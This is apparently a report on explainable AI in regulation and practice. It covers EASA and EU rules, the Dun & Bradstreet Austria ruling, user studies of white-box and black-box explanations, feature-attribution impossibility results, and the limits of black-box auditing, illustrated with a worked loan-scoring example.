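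On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA describes it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal thus keeps the scope of Issue 2. It also keeps the headings Issue 2 used for the two kinds of explainability, with explainability for engineers and investigators under AI assurance and explainability for end users under human factors.

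The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3.

EASA's current position, summarised in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), is that users, organisations and authorities need information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the role a company expects a person to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

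### What an applicant can demand

The refused applicant depends on general law instead of a specialist regulator. Zednik reads the General Data Protection Regulation as giving applicants a right to learn which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the system represents those factors or calculates the result. He finds this reasonable because people own their data, while the company owns the structures and processes that handle it.

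In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer had asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation requires.

The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court added that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

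This comes close to endorsing the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues recommend. The lender could tell the refused applicant which entries it had used and that a third year at the address would have secured the loan. It would probably not have to mention z₁ and z₂. The ruling does not forbid a company to show its formula, and the lender's is short enough that some applicants would find it helpful. But the explanation has to describe what the company really did, so the lender could hardly rely on a surrogate that made the refusal seem to depend on debt alone.

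The Court also ruled that a company cannot refuse to answer just because its method is a trade secret. It must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. An official may therefore study a formula on behalf of a customer who never sees it, a division by role similar to EASA's.

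The AI Act also requires different explanations for different people. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, which Kästner and Crook cite, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

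None of these articles mentions latent representations. A lender could show its officers latent features if that helped them interpret a score, but it could also use another explanation that worked as well. The Act therefore does not settle DEEL's question for loan officers. For applicants, it requires an explanation of the decision, which a lender can usually give in terms of the application form.

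The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The Council of the EU gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the National Law Review reported that the amendments entered into force on 27 July. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, dates that both the Council and the European Parliament had backed in negotiations, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. The earlier date applies to credit scoring, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed requirements, so it is less clear when applicants can rely on it.

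### People with more than one role

Rules that divide explanations by role assume that a person's role is clear. Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 people, 16 of whom had experience in more than one role. A doctor who reviews a model's diagnoses both uses the model and checks it.

The white paper and EASA's guidance treat this checking differently. Delseny and colleagues include letting end users identify faults in the model among the reasons for wanting explanations. EASA splits a similar list into two columns and puts finding errors in the one for development and post-operation. The end-user column contains building trust, anticipating the system's behaviour and understanding its decisions. Under a strict reading of EASA's division, a doctor would get explanations designed to help them understand a diagnosis, although their job is also to notice when it is wrong.

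One argument for dividing explanations by role is that catching a wrong answer is a different task from finding the fault that caused it. Suppose a model labels a rib's shadow on an X-ray as a tumour. The doctor has to decide what to do about one patient, and may be able to reject the diagnosis once a heat map shows which spot the model relied on. The engineers have to find out why the model made the mistake and which other patients it could affect, and may need to study the latent features to do so.

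But the heat map does not help if the highlighted spot could be either a shadow or a tumour. A reliable latent feature labelled "edge of a rib" could show which it is. In that case the doctor needs, while the patient is waiting, the kind of information that EASA mainly intends for engineers.

Zednik's framework can accommodate this if it assigns the questions to tasks instead of job titles. The same doctor may ask "why" when choosing a treatment and "how" when investigating a suspicious result. Hoffman and colleagues similarly refer to both roles and groups of people, because one person can have several roles and move between them.

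This makes the position more plausible but also less informative. If doctors need to see latent features whenever a task requires it, someone still has to find out which tasks those are, and they can't learn that from a job description. EASA's levels are somewhat more useful because they depend on how far the system decides and acts by itself, which a designer knows in advance. But a suggestion to divert a flight, which a pilot has to judge in seconds, and a diagnosis that a doctor can study for an hour would both count as help with a decision.

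A designer could avoid some of the difficulty by letting people choose how much to see. Hoffman and colleagues cite a workshop at which participants from industry, academia, law and policy asked for explanations with details that people can switch on and off. The doctor could start with the heat map and open the latent features only when something looked wrong. The hospital would then not have to decide beforehand whether the doctor was a user or a checker. The extra detail would help only if the doctor could understand the features.

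## Whether seeing the inside improves understanding and trust

Several studies cited in *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) found that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. A few researchers have tested these intuitions by showing people the same model, or similar ones, in different ways.

Their experiments measure up to three outcomes. Simulatability is how well people can predict the model's decisions, trust is how much they say they trust it, and appropriate reliance is following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A loan officer who can see the formulas for z₁ and z₂ may get better at predicting which applications the model will refuse, and may also say they trust the model more. But suppose a clerk typed 2 years at the address instead of 20, so the refused applicant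 scored 6 when they should have scored 18. An officer who knew the formulas could predict the 6, say they fully trust the model and still wrongly turn the applicant away.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues compared white-box and black-box explanations. They trained a linear model to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using 15 attributes such as test scores. They recruited 199 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

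A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone else saw applicants' profiles with the model's decisions. Only the white-box screens included a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. Both the white-box and black-box screens came in a static version, where people could only browse a fixed set of profiles, and an interactive version, where they could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision.

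Participants then answered 12 questions. They had to predict the model's decisions, for example, or choose the change that would help an applicant most. Three questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that nobody could answer them from common sense. On average, the control group got 4.63 questions right and took 4.81 minutes.

| Screen | Extra correct answers compared with the control group | Extra minutes |
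|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | 2.87 | 7.07 |
| Black-box, interactive | 2.31 | 5.23 |
| White-box, static | 1.34 | 2.71 |
| Black-box, static | 0.55 | 1.06 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four screens improved understanding, but the gain from the static black-box screen is too small to distinguish from chance. They also estimate that the white-box chart added 1.09 correct answers and that interaction added 2.06. Both estimates are probably too high, because they match an analysis that counts the control group as users of the static black-box screen, although the control group never saw a decision. In a direct comparison of the screens, the chart added 0.79 correct answers on the static version and 0.56 on the interactive one. Interaction added 1.76 without the chart and 1.53 with it.

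The chart therefore seems to have helped a little, and experimenting helped about twice as much. People who could experiment with a black box also did better than people who could see the weights but not experiment. But they took longer, and had a reason to make the effort because the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a larger benefit, but only for a very simple model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used either eight features of each apartment or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the model's coefficients,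 such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. Everybody saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, including a group who had no model. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict for an apartment. The researchers measured simulatability as the distance between this guess and the real prediction:

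simulation error = |m − uₘ|

where m is the model's prediction and uₘ is the participant's guess. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. The published test statistics imply that they were ahead of the average of the other three groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect. A second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels, gave a similar result.

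The people who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors than the other three groups, including those who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

### Predicting one's own case and predicting others

Neither of these studies tested counterfactuals or Shapley values. John-Mathews (2021) compared both with a transparent model in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, a short paper of preliminary results. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months, which put them in the role of affected persons, like the lender's refused applicant.

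He divided them into four groups of 100. The first received no explanation. The second saw a points system, which gave the points for each entry and the total needed for approval. This system came from a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs. For the other two groups, a small neural network made the decision. One group saw Shapley values for all six entries, and the other saw counterfactuals for the loan's amount and duration.

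Participants then answered two questions on each of three topics: whether certain entries had counted for or against them, how to change the application to improve their chances, and what would have happened if other entries had been different. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Explanation | Which way entries counted | How to change the application | What other entries would do |
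|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

Shapley values worked best for the first topic because they show directly whether each entry counted for or against the applicant. They were almost useless for deciding what to change. One of the right answers was to ask for a larger loan, €3,500 instead of €1,500, which few people would guess. The points system and the counterfactuals showed people which changes would work.

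The counterfactual group did worst on the last topic, the applicant's property and past loans, which the counterfactuals did not mention. They did significantly worse than people who had no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew people's attention away from the other entries, and warns that companies could use counterfactuals to withhold information. This result counts against giving a loan officer only counterfactuals, but it does not refute Wachter and colleagues, who proposed them for people affected by a decision.

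People also misjudged what they had learned. With Shapley values, participants' confidence that they could successfully change their application rose from 3.97 to 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, but their answers hardly improved. With counterfactuals, participants' confidence that they could predict other decisions rose from 3.93 to 4.36, but their predictions got worse. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the white-box chart slightly improved people's answers without making them feel they understood the model better. Asking users whether they understand an explanation is therefore a poor way to evaluate it.

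The points system explained a different model from the other two explanations. The two models were about equally accurate, and John-Mathews chose an application for which both had the same Shapley explanation. But because the model changed along with the explanation, the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing users the inside of a model.

### Following the model and catching its mistakes

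In the apartment experiments, people who could predict the model's output well were no better at using it. After seeing the model's prediction, participants estimated the price themselves. On ordinary apartments, copying the prediction would have been more accurate on average than adjusting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people who saw the simple model's coefficients to stay closer to its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but found no significant difference in either of the first two experiments.

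A third experiment, with about 1,000 people, used a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the participant's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. A participant who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Showing the coefficients again made no significant difference, and neither did calling the black-box model a "human expert".

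The researchers also tested whether people would overrule the model when it was badly wrong. They used the coefficients to invent an apartment that the model would misprice, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price, because the model didn't account for how odd the combination was. People who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who saw a black box. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. These effects are small to moderate, but in the opposite direction from what advocates of transparency would expect.

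The result was similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, and among those with a model, the ones who saw the model's coefficients were the least accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates. Those who knew the coefficients had guessed the model's inflated figure quite accurately, so they were looking at a high number. The second was information overload. Participants who were studying the coefficients might have had too much to take in to notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms.

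In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them significantly worse at correcting the model's mistakes. This fits both explanations. In the fourth experiment, 800 people did the task without guessing the model's prediction. The gap returned, at just under 0.4 standard deviations, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation.

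Half of the participants in this last experiment also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people correct the model more. For one unusual apartment, it also removed the difference between people who saw coefficients and people who did not. A small, statistically uncertain difference remained for another.

The researchers take this as support for information overload. The support is fairly weak, because telling people what is wrong with a case would probably help them regardless of why they had missed it, and the researchers did not record what participants looked at. Whatever the cause, a black-box model with a warning about unusual inputs did at least as well here as a transparent model with the same warning, and better than a transparent model without one.

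### From coefficients to latent features

None of these experiments tested whether people benefit from seeing a latent space. The linear models had no latent features, only weights on inputs that everybody understands, such as the number of bathrooms. Those weights are also very close to a feature attribution. Each bar in Cheng and colleagues' chart, for example, is one attribute's contribution to the score, which a black-box explanation could also report. John-Mathews's neural network had latent features, in two layers of ten units, but he did not show them to anyone.

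Latent features could be worse or better for users. If eight coefficients are too many, a screen full of latent features is unlikely to help. But these experiments tested black-box explanations on data that is easier to explain than pixels. Black-box explanations of images are weaker, so concepts from the latent space might improve on them.

### Recognising a concept

Users of such concepts have to be able to recognise them. Elisha and colleagues tested this with 58 people for ConEx, their method for naming and locating the concepts in a picture. Each participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five. All five belonged to the same class of picture, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the object. Each participant did this for 15 examples, drawn from three methods and shown in random order.

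People chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two older methods for finding concepts automatically. Guessing would have given 20%. ConEx's concepts were therefore easier to recognise than those of the other two methods.

Like the FaCT survey, this study tested whether concepts made sense to people, not whether they improved decisions. All three methods explained pictures through concepts, so the study also did not compare concepts with heat maps or counterfactuals.

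The number of concepts matters too. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that explanations became much less useful to people when they contained more than 32 concepts, while many methods use hundreds or thousands. That limit is for people who can study an explanation at leisure, and it would be much lower for people who have to add up the contributions in their head.

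### Drawing the right conclusion from a concept

A user may recognise every concept and still not see that the model is using the wrong ones. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 people from a university participant pool. Participants judged a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. For each picture, they first said whether the AI's decision was correct. They then saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

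The explanation was the five pictures, which would all share any feature of the original picture that the AI used and differ in any feature it ignored. Three features were relevant to the danger: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing. The background was irrelevant, since all the photographs came from the same railway testing site. The researchers tested every combination of these four features over 128 trials.

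Participants did not give the AI lower ratings when all five pictures had the same background, although they should have, because an AI that relies on the background may fail when it changes.

| Feature | Average rating when all five pictures shared it | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

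Varying the background made no statistically significant difference to participants' ratings of the AI. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, while 14 did the opposite and 40 had no clear preference. An instruction video had warned all participants that explanations with very similar pictures might mean the AI would not cope with new pictures.

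When the distance from the tracks varied, participants even preferred the background to stay the same. In doing so, they favored an AI that had attended to the background rather than to how close the person was to the tracks.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants replaced a hard question with an easier one. They may have looked for the features that mattered to them instead of judging the AI's internal representation, as they were supposed to. They ignored the background because it had nothing to do with danger. The AI was simulated, so the explanation was accurate by design, but participants still failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

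An earlier study, Müller's *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found a similar preference for close matches. As Müller and Klausing describe it, an AI might explain its decision about a person walking on the tracks with pictures of people doing various things there, which would suggest that it had learned the general idea of being on the tracks. Participants rated such an AI lower than one whose pictures all showed people walking, and as low as one whose pictures consistently showed the wrong action, such as standing. Their preference was not necessarily a mistake, because what a person is doing on the tracks may well affect the danger. The later study used the background to avoid this problem.

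These results are worrying for a doctor or safety officer who is supposed to find faults by looking at concepts. But participants gave only an overall rating, which also depended on whether they agreed with the AI's decision. Nobody asked them directly whether the AI was using the background. Some may have noticed that it was but thought this too minor to lower their rating. The participants were also novices, and the study had no comparison group that saw another kind of explanation.

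In other experiments that Müller and Klausing cite, concept-based explanations did help people discover that a model relied on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on a medical image. Müller and Klausing point out that an explanation can show a watermark in isolation. In the railway pictures, people had to notice the repeated background while also looking at the person's position and movements, and then realise that the repetition was a bad sign.

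### What people say about trust and what they do

Explanations that improve understanding do not necessarily increase trust. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, none of the four screens changed how much people said they trusted the admissions model. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such an important decision at all, and others thought only a person would allow for exceptional circumstances, and knowing the model's weights addresses neither concern. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple model's coefficients were slightly more confident in its predictions than those who saw the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. However, they did not follow the predictions any more closely, and the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

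A model's accuracy seems to matter more for users' trust than its explanations do. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to identify offensive Twitter posts with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The classifier gave no explanation, a faithful one highlighting the words that most influenced its decision, or a useless one highlighting words at random. The analysis covered 286 people, about 32 for each of the nine combinations of accuracy and explanation.

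More accurate classifiers scored higher on a trust questionnaire than less accurate ones, regardless of whether or how either was explained. No explanation raised trust. For the most accurate classifier, the average score was 3.0 without an explanation and 2.7 with either faithful or random highlighting, a drop of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. For the middle one, random highlighting reduced the score from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlighting made no difference. Papenmeier and colleagues think people expected human-like reasons and were disappointed by words that merely correlated with offensive posts.

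Participants labelled each post first without the classifier and then with it, so the researchers could also observe whether they followed it. When the 97% classifier was right and a participant's first label was wrong, people adopted its answer 26% of the time without an explanation and 32% of the time with a faithful one. When the classifier was wrong and the participant's first label was right, they adopted its answer 6% of the time without an explanation and 36% with a faithful one. People with an explanation said they trusted the classifier less, but they were much more likely to replace a correct label with its wrong one.

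That last difference is based on very little data, because this classifier made at most one mistake in the 15 posts each person saw. The difference amounts to about ten people. The classifier that was right 76% of the time gave participants more chances to be misled, and with it a faithful explanation made almost no difference. Papenmeier and colleagues say that their measure of behaviour needs further testing. The highlighted words were black-box explanations, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing latent features.

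Participants seem to have confused predictability with accuracy, which is a reason to doubt what people say about predictability. The classifier with 3% accuracy always gave the opposite answer to the one with 97% accuracy, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted both equally well. But without an explanation, participants gave the inaccurate classifier an average predictability score of 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the accurate one.

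More trust is not always good. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's *"How do I fool you?"* (2019), 9.1% of participants who saw the real model trusted it, and misleading explanations raised trust. The generated pictures in LAPEX also led some people to trust a classifier more in a region where it had no real data. A developer who wants users to rely on a model appropriately would sometimes want an explanation to reduce their trust.

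### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. An explanation helps most with questions that it answers almost directly. In John-Mathews's study, Shapley values showed participants which way an entry had counted, and counterfactuals showed them what to change, but neither helped much with the other's question. Similarly, people who saw a model's coefficients predicted its output better but corrected it less. This isn't surprising, since coefficients let people work out what the model will predict but don't show them that an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom is strange.

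The amount of information matters, but so does the work that users have to do with it. Eight coefficients confused people in the apartment experiments, although a chart with 15 attributes helped people understand the admissions model. Cheng and colleagues' chart showed each attribute already multiplied by its weight, the total, and the cutoffs between decisions. People in the apartment experiments had to do such sums themselves and name a price. Cheng and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. A screen showing a few latent features and their contributions would be more like the chart than the list of coefficients, if users could tell what the features meant.

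How much time people have and when they see the model also matter. Participants in the admissions experiment could explore for as long as they liked, and those with interactive screens spent about ten to twelve minutes on the task, which a pilot with seconds to decide could not do. In the third apartment experiment, people first looked at each case without the model, which may be why seeing the coefficients did not stop them from noticing the strange ones. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they open the model's explanation.

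The evidence on expertise is thinner. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of their screens depended on education or technical knowledge, but with about 40 people on each screen they could easily have missed a difference. The participants in the apartment experiments were laypeople, and an estate agent might have spotted the extra bathrooms straight away. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who are experts, did benefit from seeing inside a model. They read its coefficients and found a weakness that would have been harder to find in a black box. But they had plenty of time and were looking for a fault, while their participants were trying to price an apartment.

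When people use a model as a tool for another task, the researchers suggest hiding its internals until the user asks for them, and training a second model to warn about unusual cases. In their fourth experiment, the researchers supplied the warning themselves, already knowing which apartments were unusual. They did not test whether a second model could find such cases reliably, or whether users would know when to ask for the internals.

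## Whether input and output explanations are enough to validate a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the weakness in their apartment model by reading its coefficients, then invented an apartment to expose it. They were validating the model, which here means checking whether it is right for the right reasons, including in cases nobody has tried yet. A model can do well on every test its developers run and still depend on something that will fail later, as the X-ray network depended on the word "portable".

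### A fault that the explanations miss

Suppose the lender's model has a third latent feature:

z₃ = max(0, D − 40), s = z₁ − 4·z₂ + 5·z₃

The new feature is zero for anyone with a debt of 40 or less. Above that, every extra thousand euros of debt adds five points to the score. Training could produce this feature even though no lender would want it. Perhaps a manager used to vet everyone with a debt above 40 and accepted only people with large savings, which the form does not record. Nearly all of them repaid, so the training data associates large debts with good repayment.

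The refused applicant has a debt of 12, so z₃ is zero and the score is still 6. Compared with the reference applicant who scores 26, the Shapley values are still −6, −2 and −12, because no mixed application has a debt above 12. An income of 34, a debt of 8 or a third year at the address would still be enough for approval. The one new counterfactual is a debt of 44.4, which would also bring the score to 10. But the search returns the nearest change, and this one is 6.48 away, compared with 0.25 for the third year at the address.

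For an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 50 and five years at the address, the old model gives a score of 0 and refuses the loan, while the new one gives 50 and approves it.

An engineer who reads the formula can see the fault immediately, because the weight on z₃ has the wrong sign. Someone who can only submit applications will find it if they try one with a large debt. If one past application in 200 had a debt of 42 or more, a random sample of 100 would include none of these about 61% of the time.

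### What an attribution reveals about nearby cases

An attribution can expose this fault if somebody requests one for an affected applicant. Measured against the same reference applicant, the debt of 50 contributes +27 points, which should alarm any loan officer. However, attributions can mislead people about what would happen if an input changed.

An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 42 and five years at the address scores 10 and just qualifies. A reference applicant who differs only in having a debt of 10 scores 20, so the attribution for debt is −10. Reducing the first applicant's debt to 41 lowers the score to 5, and the model refuses the loan. In another model, the score might fall in a straight line from 20 to 10 as debt rises from 10 to 42. Debt would get the same attribution of −10, but a slightly smaller debt would raise the score. An officer who saw only the attribution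 would naturally expect this second behaviour from either model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

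Suppose an officer uses attributions to test the claim that more debt lowers an applicant's score. Specificity is how often the officer accepts the claim when it is true, and sensitivity is how often they reject it when it is false. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the officer might be facing. An officer who ignores the attributions and rejects the claim at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The theorem shows that no rule based only on the attributions can do better than this kind of guessing:

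specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result depends on three conditions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in either of the suspected ways near the case and to bend differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
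- The user knows nothing else that would narrow down the possible models, such as facts about the data or the training.

The second condition lets Bilodeau and colleagues fix how a model behaves near the applicant's case, then adjust it further away until the attribution equals any number they choose. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near that case and still have the same attribution.

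This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead. For a linear model, attributions describe the model's behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In one family of very simple formulas with a single input, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They tested whether attributions could predict both which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour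 near the case being explained, such as LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

John-Mathews found that Shapley values hardly helped people decide how to change a loan application. This finding suggests that the participants were not necessarily at fault, because the values may not have contained the information they needed to decide.

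*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a separate problem: when inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, say income in one model and debt in another. A ranking of inputs that stays the same whenever the lender retrains the model must be wrong for one of these models, unless it doesn't rank those two inputs against each other. So if the ranking changes after retraining, a validator cannot assume the model has become better or worse.

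### How far queries can go

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that validators must look inside the model. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, which is a black-box method. To find out whether an input affects the output, a tester can try n random values of it and see whether the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

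1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the width of the range being tested, and L is the most the output can change when the input changes by one unit.

Suppose a tester takes an applicant with an income of 30 and five years at the address, and varies the debt between 40 and 100. The score should stay at zero, and the tester wants to detect any deviation of 10 points or more. If the score never changes by more than 5 points per thousand euros, a bump that rises to 10 points and falls back must be at least 4 thousand euros wide. That is a fifteenth of the range, so 40 random queries would find it about 94% of the time. The effect of z₃ keeps growing with debt, so almost any query in this range would reveal it.

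The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%. Even a small picture of a handwritten digit has far more features than this, with 784 pixels.

The tester also needs a value for L. An engineer can work out a limit from the lender's formula or a network's weights, but someone who can only submit queries has to assume one.

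*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a joint project of the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz, uses a similar point to argue that a model can be certified with full access to its internal states but not as a black box. Without that access, it argues, a tester could not even assume that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and so would have to try every possible input.

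"Impossible" seems too strong, because statistics can give a weaker kind of assurance without access to the model's internals. If a tester draws 3,000 applications at random, checks every decision and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the model gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. This assurance covers only applications like those sampled. The model could still make mistakes on people with large debts, who would become more common if the lender started advertising loans to pay off other loans.

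The certification procedure that Winter and colleagues propose also relies on statistics. It requires a minimum level of performance and currently covers only low-risk uses of models trained on labelled examples. They define access as an expert's ability to trace every calculation, and state that this does not make the model interpretable. A certifier could therefore have the formula for z₃ and still pass the model without anyone checking what the feature does.

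### Faults that nobody suspects

Queries and explanations both work better when the tester knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the tester doesn't know. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the images.

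The researchers deliberately created such faults in networks trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to pictures of other classes made it switch its prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

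They first tested four kinds of heat map, all of which use the network's gradients. When a picture contained the tag and the network relied on it, the heat maps tended to highlight it. When the picture had no tag, the heat maps showed no sign of the fault, just as the refused applicant's explanation shows nothing about z₃. The maps from faulty and normal networks did differ on untagged pictures, with a similarity between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four methods (1 means identical). But an engineer who has only the faulty network cannot make this comparison.

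The heat maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it. They did not reliably reveal the blurred background even when it was present.

Concept activation vectors gave fewer false alarms. They revealed a network's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but they missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. Likewise, a loan officer who tests only whether the lender's model has a concept of a student will not learn about large debts.

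Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants knew which false signals the classifier might have learned. All participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
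|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the concept scores and the warning clearly rejected the faulty model. This is some evidence for white-box explanations, because the concept scores were the only explanation here that gave people information about the latent space. But this evidence only applies to a fault that people had already been told about. Without a warning, every explanation lowered the median for the faulty model from 4 to 3, so explanations made people a little more cautious. With the training pictures, however, people were just as cautious about the normal model.

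*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown false signals after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do so.

### What auditors gain from access

Developers can look inside their own models, but independent auditors often cannot. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that, as far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly been limited to submitting queries. Queries can show that a model has a fault, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can show that it has none. The results also depend on which queries the auditors thought to submit. A developer who knows the test queries can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

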